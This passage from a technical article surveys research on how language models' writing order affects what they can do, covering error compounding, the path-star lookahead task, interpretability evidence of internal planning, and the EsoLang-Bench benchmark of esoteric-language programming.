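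Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) also found in *LED* that free order adds little by itself. They studied masked diffusion models that write text in fixed-size blocks. Such a model can fill in each block in any order, and every position in the block can use information from every other, but the model remains within TC⁰ even with a scratchpad of logarithmic length.

The ability to erase makes a larger difference. Neither a left-to-right model nor a standard masked diffusion model can reuse the space taken up by a token, even if the token records a dead end. Yang and colleagues prove that with room for S tokens, these models can solve only problems that take at most about S³ steps. They also consider a diffusion model that can turn tokens back into blanks, insert new blanks and delete old ones. This model can try a digit in a Sudoku, find a contradiction, erase the digit and reuse the cell.

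Such a model needs only enough context to hold the computation's memory. With a context of polynomial length, it can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, which includes all NP-complete problems. It may still take exponentially many steps, so Yang and colleagues prove a saving in memory, not a quick way to solve hard problems. Zhou and colleagues found that even a model with a workspace of constant size, if it can rewrite that workspace repeatedly, can evaluate nested logical expressions of any depth, a task that probably lies outside TC⁰.

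Insertion can also make it easier to keep a structure valid. Yang and colleagues consider strings of matching brackets in which either half of a pair may come first. A model that inserts matching pairs anywhere can produce every valid string and no invalid ones. Any transformer that writes the string directly from left to right has a length beyond which it can't guarantee every valid string a chance of appearing. It would have to keep track of all the open brackets, and a fixed number of layers is probably not enough to do this for long strings.

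A left-to-right model can't always get round this by listing its edits. If it writes "insert a colon at position 4", everything after position 4 moves, and the next edit refers to the new positions. The model has to reconstruct the current text from the whole list, which is harder than looking up a token by its position. Yang and colleagues prove, under assumptions from complexity theory, that no transformer of fixed depth can imitate every editing process in this way. They accept that a transformer could do so by periodically writing out the current text, but think this would make training awkward.

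### Do errors compound?

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, is the best-known proponent of the claim that errors compound. He argues that if each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an n-token answer is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls exponentially as n grows. He concluded that autoregressive models are "doomed" and repeated this at New York University in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

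With an error rate of 0.1% per token, a 2,000-token program would be correct only about 14% of the time. To reach 90%, the model could make only about one error in every 19,000 tokens. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, expresses this as a half-life. The chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens at a 1% error rate and about every 700 at 0.1%.

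Miranda accepts the algebra but identifies three assumptions behind it: the error rate is the same for every token, errors are independent, and the model can't recover from them. LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

A version of the formula holds without assuming independence. Let eₜ be the probability of an error at token t when every earlier token is correct. The probability of a fully correct answer is exactly (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₙ). This probability falls exponentially with length only if the error rates do not approach zero as the text gets longer.

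Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that they don't. They divide tokens into a few "key" ones, which depend on distant context, and a large majority that grammar and the surrounding text make easy. If k of the n tokens are key, their formula is

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

If a text has 1,000 tokens, of which 50 key tokens have an error rate of 1% and the rest have an error rate of 0.001%, the chance that the whole text is correct is about 60%. A uniform error rate with the same average, about 0.05%, gives the same chance, so dividing the errors unevenly doesn't help in itself. The improvement has to come from key tokens making up a smaller share of the text as it grows. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that they do, but haven't fitted the formula to data from any benchmark. Their suggestion seems plausible for an essay that keeps returning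 to the same facts, but less so for Befunge, where one extra space can break a program and nearly every character is key.

The more common reply is that models can correct themselves. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed* pointed out that a model can write a wrong answer while reasoning, notice the mistake and end with the right one. The chance of being wrong can therefore fall as the text gets longer. Miranda proposes testing a model in which the text moves between on track and off track. If the chance of going off track is 1% per token and the chance of recovering is 10%, the chance of being on track settles at about 91% and stays there as the text gets longer.

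This reply is strong for scratchpads but weaker for final answers. A model that misplaces a `v` in a scratchpad can write a corrected grid below it. If it makes the same mistake in the program itself, it can recover only by making the rest of the grid work around the error. LeCun's formula therefore describes a long, brittle output written in one pass better than it describes a model that reasons first.

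Errors can also make later errors more likely, in which case the formula overestimates how much of the answer will be correct. A model trained only by teacher forcing has not been trained to continue from its own mistakes, a problem that *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) calls exposure bias. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model in which each earlier error raises the chance of failure at every later step, but does not estimate the size of the effect.

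*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* is somewhat reassuring, because the network size its theorem requires doesn't grow with document length. But the theorem compares the model's next k tokens with real text when both follow an opening from a real document. It covers errors that build up within those k tokens, but not what happens once the model has been continuing its own text for much longer.

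LeCun's formula doesn't depend on the order of the tokens. A masked diffusion model that can't revise the tokens it has filled in also needs every token to be right, so its chance of success is the same kind of product. Where the argument holds, it supports letting models revise their work, which changing the writing order alone doesn't do.

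## Does training on the next token teach a model to look ahead?

LeCun's formula assumes a model that is already right at nearly every token. Bachmann and Nagarajan built the path-star task to test whether next-token training produces such a model. The task is simple enough to solve by hand, but models trained on 200,000 examples did no better than guessing. They went wrong at the first real decision, before errors could compound.

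### The path-star task

A path-star graph has a start node in the middle and several arms of equal length leading out from it. The model has to write the route from the start to a goal, which is the last node of one of the arms. Here is a graph with two arms:

```
7 → 5 → 1 → 8
7 → 3 → 9 → 4
```

The model receives it as a shuffled list of edges, the links between neighbouring nodes, followed by the start and the goal:

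```
9 4 | 7 5 | 1 8 | 3 9 | 7 3 | 5 1 / 7 8 =
```

The correct answer is `7 5 1 8`. Each edge lists the node nearer the start first. The node numbers are random in every example, so memorising that 5 leads to 8 doesn't help.

Only the 5 is hard to predict. The 7 is a copy of the start node. Two edges leave it, to 5 and to 3, and neither shows which arm ends at 8. After the 5, the model only has to follow the single edge from each node to the next. The easiest way to find the 5 is to work backwards from the goal: the edge into 8 comes from 1, and the edge into 1 comes from 5. A model that writes the route forwards has to work this out before it writes the 5, so the task tests little besides lookahead.

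### How teacher forcing creates a shortcut

Teacher forcing splits the example into separate predictions, and in each one the network sees the correct answer so far.

| Answer so far | Next token | What the network needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| `7` | `5` | trace the route back from the goal |
| `7 5` | `1` | find the edge that starts with 5 |
| `7 5 1` | `8` | find the edge that starts with 1 |

The network can make the last two predictions by edge lookup, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. Networks learn the shortcut quickly, and the loss on the later tokens falls almost to zero. Those tokens then provide almost no training signal for learning to trace routes backwards. The loss on the hard token stays at the level of random guessing, which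 is ln 2 (about 0.69) with two arms and ln 5 (about 1.61) with five.

The one hard token in each example is difficult to learn from because getting only some of the steps right doesn't improve the prediction. A network that steps back correctly from 8 to 1 and then makes a wrong step lands on an arbitrary node. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that training therefore has to find the whole chain of steps at once. If each step could be any of ten operations, a chain of five has 100,000 possible combinations and a chain of 20 has 10²⁰. They concede that this may be too pessimistic here, since every step is the same lookup. A network that already tended to repeat one operation would have only ten possibilities to try.

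Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Belief State Transformer* that once a network has perfected the shortcut, learning the correct route is at least as hard as learning parity. Parity is the task of telling whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. It is known to be hard for networks to learn by gradual adjustment, because knowing all but one of the symbols still leaves both answers equally likely.

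### What the experiments found

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small 12-layer transformer from scratch, fine-tuned the pretrained 36-layer GPT-2 Large, and trained a Mamba model, which carries information forward in a running memory instead of using attention. The training and test graphs in each experiment had the same shape, so the models were never tested on longer routes than those in training. The table gives GPT-2 Large's accuracy under standard training and two alternatives. The number of nodes per route includes the start.

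| Arms | Nodes per route | Guessing an arm | Standard training | Answer hidden in training | Answer reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 50% | 49.2% | 0% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 5 | 10% | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 5 | 5% | 3.5% | 0% | 99.9% |

Under standard training, the other two models also scored at or below the guessing rate. To check that they were using the shortcut, Bachmann and Nagarajan started them on a random arm. On graphs with up to ten arms, the models followed that arm to its end more than 95% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. When the small transformer received the correct first step, it completed even 40-node routes with very few errors.

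Reversing the answer to `8 1 5 7` lets a model find each token with a single lookup, because only one edge leads into each node. All three models then scored above 96%, except on graphs with 20 arms, where the two trained from scratch failed. The graphs and networks were the same as before, so the models must have been able to read the edge list.

Hiding the answer during training also removes the shortcut. The network is given dummy tokens in place of the correct nodes and has to predict the whole route from the graph alone. GPT-2 Large learned the nodes nearest the goal first and the one next to the start last, as we would expect if it was working backwards. But training this way is hard. GPT-2 Large failed completely on the longest routes and on graphs with 20 arms, the small transformer learned only the easiest graph, and Mamba learned none.

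In a further control, GPT-2 Large had to predict only the hard node. The shortcut was useless here, yet accuracy stayed at 50.2% with two arms and 18.9% with five. So the hard node is difficult to learn by itself. The shortcut removes the help that the rest of the route could have given, but it doesn't seem to draw the network away from a solution it would otherwise find.

### Is the problem the training or the writing order?

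These results rule out the architecture as the cause of the failure, since both transformers and Mamba fail under one kind of training and a transformer succeeds under others. They don't fully separate the effect of training from the effect of output order, because reversing the answer changes both, and the models trained with the answer hidden also wrote all the nodes in parallel at test time.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner comparison in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*. Their networks had extra outputs that predicted tokens further ahead during training, but at test time they used only the ordinary next-token output and wrote from left to right. On graphs with two arms and five nodes per route, networks trained only on the next token stayed at 50% accuracy regardless of the amount of training data. Training them to predict one extra token raised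 accuracy to 100% with 500,000 examples. The extra token probably helps because predicting it is an easier version of the same problem. At the start of the route, the extra token is the second node, which is one lookup closer to the goal than the first.

Huang and colleagues also prove why this works for a two-layer transformer and routes of three nodes. The network can solve the task simply if its first layer picks out the goal and its second finds the edge leading into it. But the goal is never the correct next token after the start, so early in training the next-token loss pushes the first layer away from the goal. The goal is the correct token one place later, and the loss on that prediction pushes the first layer towards it. However, the proof covers a heavily simplified network, and Bachmann and Nagarajan expected ordinary models to learn three-node routes easily, so it may explain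 the simplified network better than real ones.

The experiment with extra outputs shows that a model can write the path-star route from left to right if its training is different, even though the task is often cited against left-to-right models. Output order still affects how hard the task is, because only the forward route needs lookahead. A model with poor training can therefore do well on the reversed route but fail on the forward one.

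### Objectives that reach past the next token

Kitouni and colleagues tried the fill-in-the-blanks training that had solved their key-and-value task. It approximates the average loss over every possible order σ of the tokens:

L = average over σ of −Σₜ log p(x_σ(t) | x_σ(1), …, x_σ(t−1)).

If the answer is `7 5 1 8`, the network sometimes has to fill in `7 _ 1 8`, sometimes `7 _ _ 8` and sometimes `7 _ _ _`, so it learns to predict the hard node with different numbers of later nodes visible. On two-armed graphs, this model scored 100% and a standard one scored 50%. Adding reversed copies of the sequences to standard training gave 49%. Seeing reversed text was therefore not enough, and reversal helped Bachmann and Nagarajan's models because they could also answer in reverse. Masked diffusion models are trained in much the same way as this network, and Trainin and colleagues found that they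 learn this task more quickly.

In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) edited the training text and left the network and the loss almost unchanged. In half of the examples, they copied a later part of the route to just after the start node, between two special markers. The example would become 7, then a marked 1, then 5, 1 and 8. The network learns to name a later stop before choosing the first step. They fine-tuned the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on 200,000 graphs. On five-node routes with 2, 5 and 20 arms, accuracy rose from the guessing rate to 100%, even when the model answered directly, without first naming a later stop. On ten-node routes, the better of their two versions scored 50% when it answered directly and 91% when it first wrote a later part of the route itself.

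The same edit also helped on a less artificial task, where the model follows an algorithm for sorting the nodes of a graph into groups whose members can all reach one another. On the largest graphs, accuracy rose from 27% to 48% when the model answered directly, and to 51% when it first wrote a future step.

Hu and colleagues changed the network itself. Their Belief State Transformer has one encoder that reads the beginning of a text forwards and another that reads the end backwards. The network uses each pair of a beginning and an end to predict the token that follows the beginning and the token that precedes the end. A text of T tokens provides roughly T² pairs, so the network gets many more training signals from the same data. At test time the backward encoder receives an empty ending, and the model writes from left to right as usual. The model solved graphs with two and five arms and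 routes of up to 20 nodes, including those on which training with the answer hidden had failed. When Hu and colleagues removed either the backward encoder or the prediction of the preceding token, accuracy fell to the level of guessing.

Training with the second encoder requires more computation. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a small extra network that predicts the transformer's next internal state from its current state and the next token. Developers can discard this network after training. Teoh and colleagues report that their method also improves lookahead over next-token training. Noci and colleagues found that their lookahead method, which had raised Sudoku scores, improved results on mazes as well.

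Blocking the shortcut can't be the only reason these methods work. Huang and colleagues tested trees that branch at every step, so knowing the previous node isn't enough to determine the next one. On these trees, next-token training improved with more data and larger networks, but predicting several tokens still did better in most settings. In Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, predicting seven tokens ahead raised accuracy only from 60.3% to 64.9%. But in solving logical formulas like those in Lin and colleagues' proof, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 87.5%. This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only worst cases, but it shows that a kind of network that scores low after next-token training can score much higher when trained another way.

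Some developers already train models to predict several tokens. Huang and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3, a leading model, as an example. Evidence about strict next-token training may therefore not apply directly to every current model.

### Can ordinary next-token training succeed?

The most direct reply to Bachmann and Nagarajan comes from Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, which argues that the task is unusually badly suited to learning and that small changes make it learnable. Frydenlund trained small eight-layer transformers from scratch on 100 million freshly generated graphs. Standard training still failed, even on graphs with only nine nodes. Several changes led to success on small graphs while keeping teacher forcing and next-token prediction:

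- hiding or replacing random parts of the answer that the network sees during training
- choosing the goal from anywhere along an arm, instead of always using its end
- mixing graphs with arms of different lengths
- training on a certain kind of branching tree and testing on ordinary path-star graphs

The shortcut is still available when the goal or the length varies, so it cannot fully explain the failure. Frydenlund proposes instead that a network needs to train on smaller versions of the problem. If the goal in the example is 1 instead of 8, the network has to trace back only one edge to find the 5. Once it has learned to do that, it can extend the same operation to two edges. The original task doesn't include these easier cases, since every route has the same length and every goal is at the end.

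Hu and colleagues had also tried moving the goal along the arm, without success. When Frydenlund repeated this under conditions closer to the original, with a fixed set of training graphs and the goal placed after the edge list, only three of 20 runs succeeded, so a researcher who tried it a few times could easily conclude that it never works. Such differences in setup may also explain why Trainin and colleagues found that left-to-right models learn the task with enough examples, while Frydenlund's models failed after 100 million.

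One of these details does concern left-to-right processing, but of the input rather than the output. In a standard language model, each position can use information only from earlier positions, so the network has to combine the edges `1 8` and `5 1` differently depending on which comes first in the list. When Frydenlund kept the edges of each arm in order, while still mixing them with edges from other arms, the models learned the task on small graphs without any other help.

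Frydenlund also had models write a scratchpad that matched the first node of each arm with its last. The models could usually identify both sets of nodes but couldn't pair them up, and only four of 80 runs solved the task. Frydenlund concludes that the difficulty is in tracing an arm and has little to do with planning. This conclusion depends partly on what counts as planning. Choosing an arm is trivial once a model has traced the arms, but tracing them before writing is the lookahead that the task was meant to test.

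A better objection is that someone had to know the structure of the problem to make these changes, and none of them worked well on larger graphs. But most collections of real text contain short and long versions of the same kind of problem, so they may supply the easier cases without anyone's help. That seems plausible, though these experiments don't test it.

### How many steps ahead can a model learn to look?

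Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured the longest arms a model can learn through ordinary training without easier cases. They trained each model on a single arm length, asked only for the first node of the route, and counted a length as learned if the model did detectably better than chance. A small transformer trained from scratch learned arms of three nodes beyond the start, as in the example above, but failed at four. Bachmann and Nagarajan's shortest arms had four, which helps explain why the failure in their experiments looked total.

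Much larger models did only slightly better. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps after fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues couldn't fine-tune GPT-5.4, but it reached seven steps with a few worked examples in the prompt and its reasoning switched off. Scale helped much more with the number of arms than with their length.

The exact limit depends on the set-up. Thankaraj and colleagues found that the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 learned five-node routes with two and five arms by plain next-token training. Xu and colleagues' seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 failed at the same length. Llama was trained on whole routes and Qwen only on first nodes, which may explain the difference, but the models differ in other ways too. Llama still did no better than guessing with 20 arms or ten-node routes.

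Models trained on arms of six, seven or eight steps never rose above chance, yet some trained on five-step arms could then handle up to eight. Models of this kind therefore had the capacity for the longer problems but couldn't discover the method from those problems alone. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers trained on a mixture of easy and hard graphs looked at least 15 steps ahead, which fits Frydenlund's account well. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the backward search before answering, the models learned to handle 20 steps within 20 training updates.

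Next-token training can teach a model to look ahead, so Bachmann and Nagarajan's finding of complete failure no longer holds. But when training shows only finished answers to problems of one fixed length, models still learn to look just a few steps ahead, and making them much larger adds only a few more steps.

It is much less clear whether this matters for ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggested, but didn't test, that a model trained on novels would learn to write a plot's resolution from the backstory already on the page, and so never learn to plan the backstory. When Thankaraj and colleagues trained a model on children's stories with future sentences moved forward, GPT-4 picked its stories over a standard model's only 40% of the time, unless the user supplied a goal for the story. Hu and colleagues, however, did report better stories from their model.

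Grid programs could suffer from a similar shortcut. A network learning the Befunge countdown is given the correct first row when it predicts the second, so it can learn to put the `^` under the `>` without learning why the `>` was there. It has to learn to write the `>` from the loss on that token. But the return path in a countdown is short, and real programs vary in length, so the training data probably includes the easier cases that Frydenlund found necessary. The path-star results give more reason to worry about long, intricate layouts, especially in a language with few small programs to learn from.

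## Do trained models plan internally before they write?

The path-star experiments tested whether training can teach a model to look ahead. Researchers can also take a model that already writes well and search its internal activity for decisions about words it hasn't written yet. Such a search bears on the second premise of the argument about grid programs, that the model has not made the later decisions when it writes the early tokens.

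### What would count as a plan

At each position in the text, every layer of a transformer produces a list of numbers, the internal state at that position. Attention lets later positions read these states. At the end of one line, a model could therefore choose a word for the next line, store it in the internal state there, and use it while writing that next line. The text would show no sign of this. In the Befunge countdown, a model could likewise store the decision to loop while writing the `>`.

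The simplest way to look for such a decision is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a later word from an internal state. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a successful probe isn't enough to show planning. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict many future tokens, but the task needs no planning. They also require that the internal representation of a later word cause the model to write that word (forward planning) and shape the words in between so that they lead up to it (backward planning). Researchers test both conditions by altering the internal state and seeing how the text changes.

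Backward planning matters more for writing order, because a model that has made a later decision but doesn't use it to choose the early tokens still has to guess them. Some of the published evidence is weak by this standard. For example, *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) counts a model as planning if a probe can predict properties of its whole response, such as length, before the model writes the first token. But if the prompt asks for fifty examples, a probe could predict a long answer whether or not the model has planned any of them.

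### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

The best-known evidence comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's study of its Claude 3.5 Haiku model (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025). The researchers built a replacement network that imitates the model using 30 million units called features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept or word. They used this network to trace which features contributed to each output token, then checked the results by altering those features in the original model.

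Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, six words before the rhyme, although the researchers had expected the model to pick a rhyme only at the last word. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". This line no longer contained a comparison, and the tracing showed that the "rabbit" features had helped to produce the word "like" in the original. Changing the planned word at positions other than the line break had no effect.

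They then injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but no longer rhymes.

The 70% figure measures how well the model follows a plan researchers implanted, not how often it makes one itself. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. In the rest, the model may not have planned, or the replacement network may have missed the relevant features. They also present their examples as success cases and report that the method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The study is strong evidence that a left-to-right model can build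 a line around its last word, but it doesn't show how often models do so.

The same paper describes how the model handles a carry in addition. Given 36 + 59, it uses one route to estimate the sum at around 92 and another to work out that the answer ends in 5, then combines the two results to get 95. It does this at the equals sign, so it has handled the carry before it writes any of the answer.

### Do other models plan their rhymes?

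In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's internal states over lines with one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and added the difference to the state at a single token. This changed one model's line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed.

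Maar and colleagues tested for backward planning by taking second lines that the models had written normally, removing the first line and the final word, and asking the model to fill in the missing word. All 23 models restored the intended rhyme more often than chance. They conclude that this kind of planning is universal and already present in models with one billion parameters, the smallest they tested.

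However, the location of the change matters. The change worked at the last word of the first line in all the models, but it had a pronounced effect at the line break only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, two of Google's open models. The state at the last word also records what the model has just read. If the change makes "wing" look like a word ending in "-ight", the model could look back at that word near the end of the next line and rhyme with the wrong sound, without having chosen anything in advance.

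In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) examined this by copying internal states between runs. For example, they gave a model a first line ending in "fright" and replaced its state at one token with the state from a run where the line ended in "fear". The table shows how often the second line then switched to the other rhyme. Each figure is based on 100 lines but only five pairs of prompts.

| Model | State replaced at the last word | State replaced at the line break |
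|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model in each of the three families, but only Gemma-3-27B used the information from that position. The other models continued to use the earlier rhyming word. So a probe can find information about a future word at a position even when the model never uses it from there. In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions.

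Hanna and Ameisen describe how Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters find a rhyme without much planning. Near the end of the second line, features marking that the line is about to end become active and direct the model's attention back to the end of the first line, where it picks up the sound it needs. When the researchers altered the rhyme features, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. But the altered line led up to the new rhyme no better than the original line did, so the researchers found forward planning but little backward planning.

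This seems to contradict Maar and colleagues, who also tested Qwen-3 models. Part of the explanation may be that Maar and colleagues hid the first line when they asked for the missing word, so even slight help from the second line would show up. A model would also pass their test if it began preparing only a word or two before the rhyme, since "bathed in a golden" already makes "light" likely. Hanna and Ameisen found signs of such short plans in the larger models, for phrases like "in the night". The two teams may therefore disagree more about how much foresight to call planning than about what the models do.

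### Articles, verbs and code

Choosing between "a" and "an" requires knowing the next word. In the LessWrong discussion *tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, an Anthropic researcher gave the example of answering "An astronomer" when asked what to call someone who studies the stars. Next-token training rewards this small amount of planning because the model has to predict "An" correctly.

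Hanna and Ameisen tested the same ability with prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The two smallest Qwen-3 models always chose "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Its features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article, and suppressing such features made "an" less likely. When mid-sized models wrongly wrote "a", making the features five times as strong made them choose "an" much more often. The features had almost no effect when "a" was correct, probably because the models choose "a" by default.

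Some models below 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog". They didn't use the later token, "1", to choose the earlier one, "are". The argument about writing order predicts this failure, though here the distance is one word.

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) looked for both kinds of planning in code written by Gemma-2-2B. They counted a feature as part of a plan if it represented a future token and if suppressing it changed the next token, removed the future token from the output, and changed at least one token between the two. By this test, the model planned in 13 of 60 short Python exercises that it had solved and improvised in 11. The other 36 fitted neither label, for example because the future token was already in the prompt or because the suppression turned the output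 into nonsense.

In one exercise, the model had to write Python code to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which is `x[1]` because Python counts from zero. Eight tokens before the `1`, when the model was about to write a comma, features for the `1` were already active. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed these features, the model closed the bracket instead and left out the sorting rule. This shows that the comma depends on something related to the later `1`. But the features could represent the prompt's instruction to use the second element, rather than a decision about which token to write later. These two possibilities are hard to separate in code exercises because the request often specifies much of the answer.

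The model also planned badly in some cases. One exercise asked for the tetrahedral numbers, given by n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. The version of Gemma without instruction training had features for the correct `2` but also for a minus sign, and it wrote a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign features made it write the correct formula. On Anthropic's carrot couplet, Nainani and colleagues found no planning. Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and the features for "habit" began to matter only at the final word.

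### Preparation or by-product?

Even when an internal state helps with later tokens, the model may not have computed it for that purpose. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguish two explanations in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* In pre-caching, the model computes something that doesn't help with the next token because it may help with a later one. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and some of this happens to help with later tokens too.

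Next-token training can encourage pre-caching. Later positions read the states at earlier ones, so an error at position j also adjusts the computation at every earlier position i. If ℓⱼ is the loss at position j and θᵢ stands for the parameters as used at position i, the training signal for position i is

∂ℓᵢ/∂θᵢ + ∂ℓᵢ₊₁/∂θᵢ + … + ∂ℓₙ/∂θᵢ.

Wu and colleagues removed every term except the first, a method they call myopic training. This method does not reward a network for preparing for later tokens, so how much worse the myopic network does than an ordinary one measures how much pre-caching helps.

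The first test used an artificial task in which the answer was sometimes a sum of values calculated from the previous ten inputs. The easiest method is for each position to calculate its own value in case a later position needs it. Ordinary training taught a small transformer to do this even when there was a 90% chance that no later position would use the value. Its scaled error in that case was 0.096, compared with 1.10 after myopic training and 1.26 for always answering zero.

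On real text the difference was much smaller. A GPT-2 model had a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that could see only the current token had a loss of 5.33. About 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier text therefore remained without pre-caching. Pre-caching became more important in larger models, up to the 2.8 billion parameters that Wu and colleagues tested. But they trained on sequences of only 64 tokens, so the experiments could not have detected preparation over longer distances.

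*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also supports the breadcrumbs explanation of what probes find. In Gemma 2, features that directly helped predict the next token contributed more to predicting tokens up to five places further ahead than pre-cached features did. This weakens the evidence from probes more than it weakens the rabbit example, because a feature for "rabbit" is of little use in predicting "His", the first word of the line, and suppressing that feature changed the words that followed.

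### How far ahead do the plans reach?

Most of the demonstrated plans cover a few words or a single line. The plan extends one word ahead for the choice of "an", eight tokens for the comma in the sorting exercise, and about eight tokens on average for the rhymes in Ma and Rui's couplets. In general text, Ma and Rui's probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did.

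The range is similarly short when models write in scratchpads. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports that a probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time only for the next two tokens. The probe could predict tokens further ahead in tasks with a regular pattern, such as parity. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that internal states carried information mainly about the next few tokens in strings generated from an artificial grammar, but about much later tokens in models trained to find paths through graphs. Neither paper's results show whether the models use this information.

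Planning eight or nine tokens ahead might be enough for the countdown, where the `>` comes nine characters before the `^`. It would not be enough for a return path that crosses ten rows of 80 characters. The plans researchers have found are also simple, typically a single word or sound, whereas a large grid program needs several positions to fit together.

Current models may plan further ahead than the ones in these studies, which include Claude 3.5 Haiku, from October 2024, and open models with up to 70 billion parameters. Planning generally increased with size, but size alone doesn't guarantee it, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama model did not use the rhyme information at the line break.

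### Plans for a two-dimensional layout

Neural networks can plan on a grid. Nainani and colleagues cite studies of a chess network that represents good moves up to three turns ahead, counting each player's turn separately, and of an agent that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban and represents the sequence of pushes it needs. But those networks choose game moves rather than write out a layout as text.

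In *Autoregressive Mosaics*, Nedungadi, Oehmcke and Lüdtke (2026) asked eight open language models to write short programs that draw pictures on a 24×24 canvas. They used a probe to predict, from a model's internal state before it wrote any code, how often its drawings would fill each cell of a coarser 6×6 grid. For all eight models, the probe's predictions were better than predictions from the words of the prompt.

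For two of the models, GLM-4 32B and Gemma 2 27B, they then split the layout into a shared part, which other models also tended to draw for the same prompt, and a part particular to that model. The probe explained 55% and 57% of the variation in the shared part, but at most 0.5% in the particular part. The models therefore represented the layout that the prompt implied, but the probe detected no sign of the specific picture they were going to draw. A linear probe could have missed a plan stored in a more complicated form.

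Nedungadi and colleagues also interrupted the programs after the first drawing command and added the model's own next command, sometimes with its coordinates changed. When the changed shape landed in an area that should have been empty, GLM-4 continued drawing 85% of the time, compared with 44% when the command was unchanged. For Gemma the rates were 41% and 2.5%. They conclude that the models respond to what is already in the code instead of simply following a fixed plan. But they had predicted that a model with a plan would treat a displaced shape as an error to correct, and the extra drawing could be that correction. Since they changed the code and not the models' internal states, the experiment can't show whether the layout found by the probe influenced the drawing.

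A drawing program also differs from a grid program in that its commands include coordinates, so the model can often add a forgotten shape at the end without moving anything. None of these studies tests for an internal plan of a layout formed by the text itself, such as a Befunge program or a completed Sudoku.

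## How well do models write programs in two-dimensional languages?

A model's internal plans are hard to find, but anyone can test the programs it writes by running them. The largest test of this kind is EsoLang-Bench, which Sharma and Chopra released in March 2026 and revised in May. Models have to solve ordinary programming problems in five obscure languages, of which only Befunge-98 uses a grid.

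### Eighty problems in five languages

The benchmark has 80 problems in four tiers of 20. The Easy problems include printing "Hello World!", adding two integers and reversing a string. The Medium tier includes factorials, Fibonacci numbers and sorting, and the Hard and Extra-Hard tiers go up to classical algorithms such as finding the longest increasing subsequence. A program gets credit only if its output is exactly right for all six test inputs.

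The other four languages are linear. Brainfuck has eight one-character commands, which move a pointer along a tape of memory cells and change the numbers in them. Whitespace programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Unlambda has no variables, only functions applied to other functions. A Shakespeare program reads like a play, and the characters in the play are its variables.

Sharma and Chopra tested five models and gave each one documentation for the language, with worked examples. They compared five ways of prompting:

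- zero-shot, with only the documentation and the problem
- few-shot, with three solved problems as well
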